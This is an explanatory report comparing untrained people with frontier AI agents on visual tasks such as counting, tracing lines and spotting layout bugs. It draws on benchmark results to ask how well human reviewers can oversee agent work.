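# Where Untrained People Still Outperform Frontier AI Agents, and What This Means for Human Oversight

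## What does it mean for an untrained person to beat an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps and uses tools such as a browser, a code runner or a mouse and keyboard. People with no special training still do better than the best agents at some tasks, such as counting the objects in a crowded picture, following one line through a tangle, or editing an image in a program they have never opened before. This matters for oversight because a common safeguard is to have a person review an agent's work. We need separate evidence that a person who sees better than the agent is also good at checking its work, partly because "beat" can mean several different things.

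These agents are very strong. Before their release in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check every step, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

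### How a picture reaches a model

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes in images, and sometimes video or sound. It only turns input into output, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to press keys or open files. For an agent that works through a screen, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the task and a record of earlier steps. The model outputs an action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats.

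The harness determines what information the model receives. In the robot experiments of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra received a camera image (typically 640 by 360 pixels), 32 columns of readings from the robot's interface, the task in words and the history of the attempt so far. The harness also affects how long a model can keep working. In a harness such as Claude Code, the Fable 5 model can work for days, hand parts of the job to sub-agents and check its own work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable* product page.

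The result also depends on which routes to the goal a harness leaves open. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) tests agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications, either through the screen or through text commands, with the same goals, starting states and final checks. An agent that cannot find the crop tool in an image editor might still crop the image with one line of code. So a person who beats a screen-only agent might not beat the same model with a command line.

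Before a language model can use a picture, a separate network called an image encoder turns it into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts those numbers into the form the model uses for words. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early test of simple vision, describes this arrangement as standard. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) points to a weakness it calls "late fusion", in which the encoder finishes processing the picture before the question plays any part. If the question is whether two circles touch, a person can look again at the gap between them, but a model with late fusion must answer from an encoding made without any special attention to that gap.

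Those descriptions are two years old, and models can now use tools to work around some of the problem. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra counted better with tools because it could first point to each object and then count the points.

### Completing, finding and catching

Beating an agent can mean completing a task more often than it does. To test this, researchers give people and the agent the same task and grade the results in the same way, but there can be more than one way to grade them. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page gives two ways to score OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks. Full completion counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passed seven of ten equal checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 70% and a completion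 rate of zero. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score for the subset of tasks that works offline.

The human baseline needs the same care. Epoch AI's figure of about 1.6 hours per task is the median for a skilled person, so it doesn't show how an untrained person would do. An agent may well complete fewer tasks than a person but take less time on each. In OpenAI's timing simulation, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task.

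An agent can be good at one part of a task and still fail to complete it. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether an agent can locate a target, such as a particular button, on a professional program's screen. Because this is only one part of a task, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) keeps it separate from tests of whole workflows. Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. If a job took 20 clicks, each with an independent 92.7% chance of landing, and the agent could never undo a mistake, it would finish the job only about 22% of the time. Real agents do undo mistakes, so the true relation is looser, but an agent with a high score for clicking can still fail many jobs.

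"Beat" can also mean that a person finds a fault the model misses when both know to look for one. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this kind of task. The model receives only a screenshot of a phone page, with no reference design, and must draw a box around every fault, such as a label that runs off the edge or one square-cornered button among round ones. Sun and colleagues remark that designers see such faults at a glance. They may well be right, but a human baseline would require scores from people tested on the same screens.

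Last, a person supervising an agent may catch its error. Nobody has told the person there is anything to find. Most of the agent's work is fine, the error may have appeared on screen several steps earlier, and the person often wants to move on to something else. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing agents, often expressed high confidence after missing a silent defect, an error that produces no visible failure.

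Evidence that someone has one of these abilities does not show that they have the others. For example, someone reviewing posters that an agent makes in a drawing program might be able to make them by hand, and might spot a clipped heading at once if asked whether any text is cut off. The same person might still approve the agent's twelfth poster of the morning with its heading clipped. Conversely, many people who could not build a web page can see that its menu covers the text.

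A supervisor who is good at finding faults on request can still miss most of them in practice. The chance of catching a fault is roughly the chance of looking closely at the right moment, multiplied by the chance of finding the fault given a close look. In a hypothetical example, a person who finds 90% of faults on request but looks closely at only one screen in three will catch about 30% of them. A model that finds only 50% but examines every screen would catch 50%, even though the person is better at finding faults.

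### How the scores work

Tests of fault-finding use a few standard measures, and one example can illustrate most of them. Suppose a human or machine checker reviews 100 screens, 20 of which contain a fault, and flags 24. Of the flagged screens, 16 are faulty and 8 are fine.

- Recall is the share of real faults that the checker finds: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of faultless screens that it flags anyway: 8 of 80, or 10%.
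- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 16 of 24, or about 67%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.73.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A checker that flagged all 100 screens would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average of those is 60%, but F1 is 33%.

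Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of screens that contain a fault. If the same checker reviews 1,000 screens and only 20 are faulty, it still finds 16, but it now raises 98 false alarms on the 980 good screens. Its precision drops from 67% to 14%, even though its recall and false alarm rate haven't changed. A precision figure from a benchmark full of faults therefore won't hold in an office where most pages are fine.

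In *ScreenProof*, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest F1 of the frontier models. It found around 40% of the faults, and 35% of the boxes it drew were correct, which gives an F1 of 0.37. It flagged 18% of the clean pages. About 78% of the test screens had a fault, so its precision would be lower on a more ordinary mix with fewer faulty screens. Sun and colleagues also count a box as correct only if it overlaps the faulty element closely enough, which makes their precision stricter than the whole-screen version above.

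Pass@3 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of three attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt, it fails all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so its expected pass@3 is 87.5%.

Repeated attempts may not be independent. A model that always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% on a single attempt, and its pass@3 is also 50%. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four independent attempts at that rate would have solved about 96%, but when the model failed a task once, it usually failed it every time.

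A pass@3 score gives the model an advantage in comparisons with people if each person had only one attempt. In practice, someone also has to work out which of the three answers is right, and the score doesn't include that work.

### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly acquire "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, which people find hard, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but matched people at finding the cats only in the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has shaped seeing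 and moving for something like a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard to us only because we are new to it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for AI. Researchers have instead focused on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They find tasks that are easy for both (judging how bright an image is) uninteresting, and they make no progress on tasks that are hard for both (predicting stock prices). Leaving out those two groups makes difficulty for people and difficulty for AI look inversely related, whether or not they are.

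This objection seems right, and it applies to much of the evidence on where people still win, because benchmark designers often pick tasks that people find easy and models fail. The results can show that a particular gap exists, but not that tasks people find easy are generally hard for AI, and they are a poor basis for predicting which gaps will last.

Mobility, the other half of Moravec's claim, illustrates how unreliable such predictions are. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026), a review of where people keep an advantage, cites a 12% success rate for robots at real household tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, completed 110 of 167 episodes on the SIMPLE robot-control benchmark without any demonstrations to learn from. The tasks differ, so the two figures do not conflict, but Astra's result would have surprised most readers of Moravec.

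The newer idea of a "jagged frontier" is a weaker claim and probably a safer one. It comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI help substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The claim is that AI ability is uneven and that users cannot easily tell where its limits are, but it includes no rule about which tasks are hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) builds on the difficulty for users, arguing that a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use well if its reliability on the task at hand is hard to infer.

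People have continued to describe AI as uneven even as the models have improved. In 2025, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation spoke of "spiky intelligence" in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. No AI had then beaten a single level of the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Astra now scores 99.9% on them. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in November 2026.

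For vision, the modern evidence starts with two tests from 2024. Before building one of them, Fu and colleagues suspected that existing benchmarks barely tested sight, and found that GPT-4 did well on them when given a written caption instead of the image. They then put together 3,807 multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer from a caption, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera, or which point in a second photograph matches a marked point in the first. People averaged 95.70%, while the best model, GPT-4V, scored 51.26%, about 13 points above guessing. Specialist vision programs did much better than the language models, so the images did contain the information needed to answer.

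BlindTest, by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, is even simpler, with seven tasks that use only lines, circles, squares and letters. The tasks include judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, and identifying the circled letter in a word. Four leading models averaged 58.07%, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the shapes were farther apart, so the models could recognize the shapes but failed when precise position mattered. Fu and colleagues measured their human score, but the 100% that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues give for people is the score they expected.

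*BLINK-Twice* (2025), a harder successor, found that models still relied on a superficial reading of the image, and suggests letting them query the image repeatedly as they reason. By September 2026, both of the 2024 tests were among the 55 benchmarks in the survey by Rasheed and colleagues, which pools benchmark results by capability. GPT-6 Astra had roughly matched people in two-dimensional spatial reasoning, scoring 96.0 to their 95.8, but people still outperformed all six models in visual recognition and counting.

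## Can models tell when a screen is laid out wrong?

An agent that builds a website or an app needs to check whether its screens look right. Current models miss many layout faults and also report faults on screens that have none. People may well do better, but there are very few measurements of people on the same screens.

### Kinds of layout bug

A visual layout bug is a fault in how a screen looks, whether or not the code behind it runs. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Lens*, distinguish six types of display fault in Chinese-language apps:

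- Text overflow: text runs past the edge of its button or card.
- Cropped content: part of an icon, a word or a panel is missing because something cuts it off.
- Container overlap: two panels collide, and one hides part of the other.
- Undisplayed content: a space that should hold something is blank.
- Abnormal ellipsis: a label ends in "..." although there is room for the rest, or although it sits on a button and needs to be complete.
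- Text inconsistency: two screens contradict each other, for example about a price.

Sun and colleagues add local style faults, where an element would look fine on another page but doesn't match the rest of its own.

Ordinary software tests often miss these faults because they read the page's code, while the faults appear only in the picture the browser draws from it. Suppose a checkout page has a box containing the line "Total: €42.00", and an edit to the stylesheet gives the box a height of zero and hides anything that doesn't fit inside. An automated test finds the line, confirms the amount, and passes, but the customer sees a Pay button with no total above it. Even a test of whether the line is visible may pass, because the line keeps its normal height and only the box has collapsed. A test that measured the box would catch the fault, but someone would have to anticipate the fault to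 write that test.

A page can also look right in one window and wrong in another. In *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 Android apps full-screen and then in split-screen and foldable layouts. Cases of cut-off text rose from 1,242 to 3,528.

A screenshot also doesn't always show whether a layout is wrong. A round button that floats over a list covers part of it on purpose. The *UI-Lens* guidelines tell annotators to ignore clipped items in scrolling areas, where clipping is normal. Models can get such cases wrong. In *Spotting Setting-Related UI Display Bugs in Android Apps* (2026), a model reported the shortened label "Acces..." in a navigation bar as damage from a large-font setting, although the app shortens the label the same way at the default size.

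A model can check a page's layout by comparing two screenshots of it. In *XBIDetective*, Grewal, Graham and colleagues (2025) gave a model screenshots of a website in Firefox and Chrome and asked for meaningful differences. A fine-tuned version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, identified them with 79% accuracy across 1,052 websites. But a page that an agent has just built usually has no second version for comparison, so a model must judge it from one screenshot.

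### How ScreenProof makes and scores its faults

*ScreenProof*, published in November 2026, tests that harder task. Labelling faults on real screens by hand is slow and uncertain, so Sun and colleagues start with clean pages and add faults to them. Their program changes one thing in a page's code. For example, it might cut one button's corner radius from 28 to 9 pixels and leave the other elements unchanged. It then gets an exact label by reading the changed element's position from the browser, and takes a new screenshot. It discards any copy in which the change isn't visible.

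The main test has 2,765 screenshots. Of these, 607 are clean (120 real screens and 487 that a model generated). The other 2,158 have one labelled fault each. In 920, the problem would be a fault in any design, such as overlapping panels or a missing image. In 576, one element has a different colour, surface, corner radius or icon from others of its kind. In the other 662, a component comes from another design system, such as an iPhone tab bar on a page in an Android phone maker's style.

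A model's box counts as correct only if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width to one side only just counts. This rule is fairly strict, but imprecise boxes explain only a little of the failure. When Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, Gemini 4 Argon's F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.43.

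One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 mislabelled, either because a "clean" page had a fault or because the change was hidden or looked fine. Removing those 85 changed no model's F1 by more than 0.01, but the full effect could be larger if the unchecked items have a similar error rate.

### Missed faults and false alarms

The table gives the main results from Sun and colleagues. The last row is ProofJudge, a small critic that they trained for this task.

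| Model | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged | General faults found | Style and component faults found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 |
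| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

Among the frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults, but it also flagged most of the clean pages. A designer who used it to decide which pages to review would have to review nearly all of them.

The models caught only 5 to 19% of foreign icons. Many of these misses probably come from not knowing the phone maker's conventions rather than from failing to see the fault. Sun and colleagues had three AI judges examine 62 of the icon faults, and a majority judged that 43 of the icons looked normal on their page. Only someone who knew the conventions could tell that, say, a back arrow should have been a chevron. Claude Opus 5.5 found 3 of those 43, and the other frontier models found none. The best score on the 19 icons that did look wrong was still only 32%, so the models also have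 a real weakness in seeing these faults, though a smaller one than the overall figure suggests.

The models' results were uneven in a separate test of 367 text faults. Gemini 4 Argon found 86% of the words broken in the middle and GPT-6.1 Sol found all of them, but Argon found only 17% of the labels whose letters touched, and Sol found 27%. Opus 5.5 found 73% of the touching letters, but it again flagged most clean pages. The test also included pages on which all similar labels had the same wide spacing. These pages were consistent, so the models should have reported nothing, but Argon flagged 56% of them and Sol flagged 68%. The models seem to react to unusual spacing itself, though the fault they are supposed to find is spacing that differs between similar labels.

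More thinking time did not clearly improve Sol's F1. On a sample of 138 pages, Sol took 14 seconds per page at medium effort and 70 seconds at maximum effort.

The models can describe what counts as a fault. When Sun and colleagues asked general design questions in words, the frontier models got every one right, counting only the answers that the scoring program could read. When the researchers drew a red box around a fault and asked what was wrong, the models named it in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. They did much worse on an unmarked page. The red box shows both that the page has a fault and where it is. The test doesn't show which of these helps more, but a model asked to look over a finished page gets neither.

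### A small critic as judge and filter

Sun and colleagues made ProofJudge by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on 17,285 examples, 42% of them clean pages. ProofJudge finds about 40% of faults overall, almost exactly the same share as Gemini 4 Argon, so its higher F1 comes from precision. It is better than Argon at general faults and worse at mismatched styles.

ProofJudge's false alarm rate is low because it reports a fault only when it estimates the probability that the page is clean at below about 1.1%. Without that rule, it flags 25% of clean real screens and 58% of clean generated ones, but its F1 barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.46, because most pages in the test have a fault.

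The critic's score of 0.48 may be somewhat inflated, because Sun and colleagues chose it from seven variants after seeing their scores on the main test. An earlier, smaller variant reached 0.40, only slightly ahead of Argon. Such a critic can also learn a false pattern from its training data. When the researchers added 2,592 real screenshots, all labelled clean, to one training run, the resulting model flagged none of the faulty screens in an outside set of real screenshots, apparently because it had learned that real screenshots are always clean.

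Because ProofJudge costs little to run, Sun and colleagues also tried it as a first filter. It flagged 42% of pages, and GPT-6.1 Sol examined only those. Sol's false alarms fell from 38% to 1% of clean real screens, and from 36% to 4% of clean generated ones. But the share of faults found also fell by about a quarter, from 37% to 28%, because Sol never saw the faulty pages that ProofJudge had missed. When Argon replaced Sol, adding the filter lowered F1 from 0.37 to 0.33.

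### Repair is easier than knowing when to repair

Finding a fault is useful mainly if someone can then fix it. Sun and colleagues tested whether GPT-6.1 Sol could fix 85 pages, each with one mismatched corner radius, colour or surface. They also included 40 pages that needed no change. The model received each page's code and screenshot, and sometimes a hint about what was wrong.

With no hint, Sol fixed 95% of the faults and did no harm to the rest of the faulty pages, but it also changed about five of the 40 clean pages (12%). When the researchers told it exactly what was wrong, it again fixed 95% and left every clean page alone.

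Hints from another model made the repairs worse. Sol was told to fix the reported problems that were real and change nothing else, so a report about the wrong element steered it away from the actual fault. With Argon's findings as hints, the share of faults fixed fell to 55%. It fell to 25% with ProofJudge's, mostly because ProofJudge did not report these subtle faults. When the critics only chose which pages Sol should work on, Sol fixed 72% of the faults with Argon's choices and 28% with ProofJudge's.

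Sol found only 40 to 54% of these three kinds of fault from screenshots alone, but repaired 95% when it also had the code. It may have spotted many of them by reading the stylesheet, where one odd rule stands out. Sun and colleagues discarded a first run because the way they had written the fault into the code made it obvious, and they acknowledge that the revised version may still be easier to spot than a natural mistake. The repair test is therefore weak evidence of how well Sol sees. It does suggest that a model with access to the code can fix many faults it would miss in a screenshot, provided that something tells it which pages to leave alone.

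### Boundaries are harder than blanks

*UI-Lens* helps show which faults are hard, although the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. Designers labelled 4,759 screens, and for every fault type except text inconsistency, half of the screens had the fault. The table gives the average F1 score of nine models and the individual scores of two of the best-known ones.

| Fault type | Nine-model average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
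|---|---|---|---|
| Text overflow | 22% | 65% | 7% |
| Container overlap | 34% | 65% | 35% |
| Cropped content | 42% | 62% | 26% |
| Undisplayed content | 58% | 68% | 60% |
| Abnormal ellipsis | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| Text inconsistency | 11% | 25% | 19% |

The abstract by Xiang and colleagues, which covers ten models, gives slightly lower averages for text overflow, container overlap and text inconsistency.

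Models did best when the evidence was something distinct on the screen, such as three dots or an empty space. They did worst when they had to compare two edges a few pixels apart or keep track of facts across several screens. This fits BlindTest, where models recognized simple shapes but failed when exact position mattered.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 of 65% on text overflow is poor. On a set where half the screens are faulty, a checker that flagged every screen would have an F1 of 67%. GPT-5's F1 of 7% means that it missed more than nine in ten of the overflow faults. Across the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 81% of faults with a precision of 57%, while ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL found 27% with a precision of 76%. The models differed widely in how readily they flagged faults, and none combined high recall with high precision. Changing the prompt barely helped. Showing the two strongest models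 a worked example raised their F1 by at most 2.5 points.

### Faults that appear while using an app

In practice, a tester has to use the app, and a fault may appear only after several steps. *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 508 faults in 61 real Android apps. Just under half are display faults, and the rest are behavioural, such as a button that does nothing. The agents received tasks that led them toward the faulty part of an app but did not mention the fault.

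Chen and colleagues scored three steps separately: reaching the right part of the app, triggering the fault if it needs an action, and recognizing and reporting it. Agents running in coding harnesses such as Claude Code usually got to the fault but often failed to report it, with average recall of 94% for reaching, 86% for triggering and 51% for reporting.

The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, reported 57% of all faults. It reported 54% of layout faults, such as overlaps and misalignment, which was the highest share of any system. Most systems did better on garbled text and broken icons, which look wrong in any app, than on layout, where a checker needs some idea of what the designer intended.

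GPT-6 Astra also did better in a coding harness, reporting 55% of the faults inside OpenAI's Codex and 45% when it worked alone. From the records, Chen and colleagues found that agents in coding harnesses looked again before deciding, so they were less likely to mistake a half-loaded page for a broken one. They also found that agents sometimes missed a fault because they took it for their own mistake. If a button does nothing, for instance, an agent may conclude that it clicked in the wrong place. A person who knows how to tap a button would probably be quicker to blame the app.

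Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall rose from 36% to 61% with the addition of verifiers, which separately check what happened against a written description of how the app should behave. This suggests that part of the difficulty is knowing what the app is supposed to do, which a person may not be able to tell from a screenshot either.

### Where models do well

On real screens with plainer faults, the best models do much better. *Owl Eyes* (2020) introduced a specialized image network, OwlEye, and a set of Android screenshots, some with problems such as overlapping text, missing images or the word "null" where a value should be. On its own test data, the network reached 85% precision and 84% recall. Sun and colleagues gave 600 of the screenshots, half of them faulty, to current models. Gemini 4 Argon identified 96% of the faulty screens but wrongly flagged 28% of the normal ones, for an F1 of 0.86. ProofJudge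 had an F1 of 0.72.

This result is evidence against the claim that models in general cannot see layout faults. But the task is easier than the main ScreenProof test, because the model only has to say whether a screen has a fault, not locate it. The baseline is also higher, since flagging every screen would give an F1 of 0.67. False alarms remain a problem even on this easier task. GPT-6.1 Sol found every faulty screen but also flagged 63% of the normal ones.

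Sun and colleagues also compared 21 models and variants across the two tests. Models that flagged many clean real screens in ScreenProof also flagged many normal OwlEye screens, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation for F1 was only 0.58. Results on the artificial faults therefore predict quite well which models will raise false alarms on real screens, but less well which will score best overall.

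Training can also help a great deal. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model and gave it a numbered list of each screen's elements along with the picture. It reached an F1 of 87% on overlapping elements. Mao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs*, trained a four-billion-parameter model for UXBench, their set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about faults in phone screens, such as a pop-up with no close button or a message that blocks a control. The small model answered 80% correctly, compared with 66% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Random guessing would give about 40%.

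Mao and colleagues also write that their approach surpasses human experts, but they report no human score to support this. The experts in their study checked the answer key, and the researchers report comparisons only with other models.

### How people compare

None of these results compares a model's score with an untrained person's on the same screens. Sun and colleagues say that designers see such faults at a glance, but they tested no people and leave a study with designers to future work. There is therefore very little direct evidence comparing people and models on layout bugs, much less than for counting or simple spatial judgements.

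The limited human evidence mostly concerns experts who labelled or checked data. Eight designers, averaging almost eight years' experience, labelled the screens for *UI-Lens*. On a sample of 1,000 labels, their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. So trained people who look carefully and follow written rules largely agree on what counts as a fault. However, their labels are used as the correct answers, so they can't also be used to score human performance. In the user study for *Owl Eyes*, people judged 90% of the tool's fault locations correct, but confirming a fault already marked is easier than finding one.

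Research on graphics bugs in video games leaves a similar gap. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection* (2026) tests GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now dated model, on 41 hours of gameplay. Half of the frames it flagged had real bugs, and reviewing only the flagged frames would leave a person with 2,002 to check instead of 4.3 million. But these figures don't measure how many bugs a person would have found in the same footage, and a person who sees only the flagged frames cannot catch bugs the model missed.

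Any advantage people have probably depends on the type of fault. Frontier models already find nearly every word broken in the middle, so people could do little better there. Untrained people would also have no way to recognize an icon as foreign if only the phone maker's style guide identifies it as such. They seem most likely to do better on small but visible faults, such as letters that touch, and on ordinary pages with nothing wrong.

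## Which visual judgements do people still make better?

People still outscore frontier models on most visual judgements with published scores for both. Their lead is widest in recognizing what a picture shows, locating objects in a three-dimensional scene, and counting. The best model now matches people at reading text and solving flat spatial puzzles, and models do better than people on charts, documents and mathematics set in pictures. The best models answer almost all very easy questions correctly on a single try, but they don't always get the same question right when asked again.

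### The overall picture

In their September 2026 survey, Rasheed and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with five other models: Muse Spark 1.3, Qwen 3.8 Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Fable 5. They divided computer vision into 34 capabilities and gave a human score for 16 of them. The table shows 14 of those 16, starting with the widest human lead over the best model.

| Judgement | People | GPT-6 Astra | Other five models |
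|---|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition | 98.9 | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 |
| Locating objects in 3D scenes | 95.0 | 73.8 | 48.1–63.1 |
| Counting | 94.0 | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 |
| Telling similar things apart | 96.5 | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 |
| Driving scenes | 88.1 | 80.8 | 71.2–77.1 |
| Understanding video | 82.6 | 74.3 | 53.0–75.6 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 87.0 | 81.1 | 57.6–67.5 |
| 3D and multi-view reasoning | 94.1 | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 |
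| Locating objects in flat images | 96.2 | 93.1 | 77.4–87.7 |
| Scientific images | 88.6 | 86.8 | 80.5–82.3 |
| Reading text | 98.0 | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 95.8 | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 |
| Documents and charts | 89.3 | 92.8 | 89.5–91.7 |
| Visual mathematics | 78.7 | 92.5 | 78.8–82.3 |

The other two capabilities need medical training, so they are weak evidence about untrained people. Astra scores 86.0 on medical images, while people score 45.5. On microscope slides, where the hard part is telling types of cell nucleus apart, Astra scores 23.8 and people score 82.0.

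The gaps look larger as error rates. People get about 6% of the counting questions wrong and Astra about 17%, nearly three times as many. In visual recognition, people get about 1% wrong and Astra 23%. Rasheed and colleagues chose hard benchmarks on which models still had room to improve, so these results do not show that Astra misreads a quarter of ordinary photographs.

All six models beat the human score on documents and visual mathematics, though five of them only narrowly. In 2D spatial reasoning, only Astra matches people, and the other five are 7 to 17 points below the human score. Someone who relies on a different model, such as a cheaper one, may therefore still judge images much better than it does on tasks where Astra has caught up.

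In the 3D object location task, a model is given a description of an object in a scene and must draw a three-dimensional box around that object. The scoring is lenient, since a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least a quarter of the total volume the two cover. All six models beat the 46.5 scored by the older model that Rasheed and colleagues use as a reference, but people score more than 20 points higher than the best of the six.

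Rasheed and colleagues conclude that models are now better at interpreting what they see than at measuring or reproducing it precisely. This distinction explains the 3D results well, but it explains the gap in visual recognition less easily, because naming what is in a picture seems like interpretation.

The human scores come from each benchmark's own report, so different groups of people took each test. This matters most for visual mathematics, where the human score of 78.7 depends heavily on how much mathematics the test-takers knew. The survey also predates models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so some of the gaps may already be smaller.

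### Questions that people must find easy

A lead in an average score leaves open whether people find any particular question easy. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, avoid this problem by checking every question with people before it enters their test. A question has to pass five gates:

- **Clarity:** The wording settles what to count, how to treat half-hidden objects and what form the answer takes.
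- **A unique answer:** Only one answer is correct.
- **Visual grounding:** The picture alone is enough to justify that answer.
- **Human solvability:** Three ordinary adults, working separately and without seeing any model's answers, all get it right. They have 60 seconds, and they may zoom in but may not crop or enhance the picture.
- **No shortcut through the text:** The question can't be answered without the picture.

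All three must agree unless a reviewer makes an isolated mistake on a sound question, which can then stay in after a further independent review.

Su and colleagues then removed the questions that models already answered reliably, which left 2,876. They do not say which models they used for this or how many questions they removed. They also give no overall human score, because they included only questions that people had answered correctly.

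A November 2026 test gave eight models three tries at each question. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass@3 at 65.6%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max at 63.9% and ByteDance's Seed-Evolving at 58.4%. Astra therefore failed about a third of the questions on all three tries.

The overall score mostly reflects reading text, shapes and charts, which make up 71% of the questions. Scores for single abilities are more informative, although some are based on few questions. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on ten of the 21 abilities.

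| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Reading the exact text | 137 | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Visual reasoning | 32 | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| Direction and change of viewpoint | 108 | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Recognizing contours | 61 | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Mirror images | 64 | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
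| Recognizing shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Grids | 81 | 54.3% | 92.6% |

Following a line through a tangle is a standard example of something people do better than AI models. On this test, Astra traced 21 of the 25 lines (84%) correctly in at least one of its three tries, and Qwen 3.8 Max traced 20 (80%). People's advantage over these two models, the best on the test, now looks small, though 25 questions are too few to say exactly how small. People still have a large advantage over most of the other models, which traced between 28% and 48% of the lines.

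### Counting

Counting is the models' weakest ability by a wide margin. Astra scores highest of the eight models at 27.5%, and the average is 16.0%. In an earlier round of tests, no model answered correctly in any of three tries on 62% of the counting questions.

In one question, the model must count how many of the coloured rings in a picture are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106. Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, Qwen 3.8 Max answered 39, 34 and 28, and Seed-Evolving answered 171 once and 150 twice. Based on the models' written reasoning, Su and colleagues describe a kind of false measurement in which a model works through the picture region by region, listing coordinates and adding up totals that don't match what is there.

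That question also raises doubts about the human results. All three reviewers had to count 106 rings in 60 seconds, which means counting nearly two a second without a mistake. They could have done this if the rings were in neat rows. Otherwise, the question seems to require the "extensive manual counting" that the rules were meant to exclude.

Astra scored far lower on counting here (27.5%) than in the survey (82.7), partly because Su and colleagues kept only questions that models had not already mastered. The 27.5% is therefore not the rate at which Astra counts correctly in everyday use. People did better than Astra in both sets of results.

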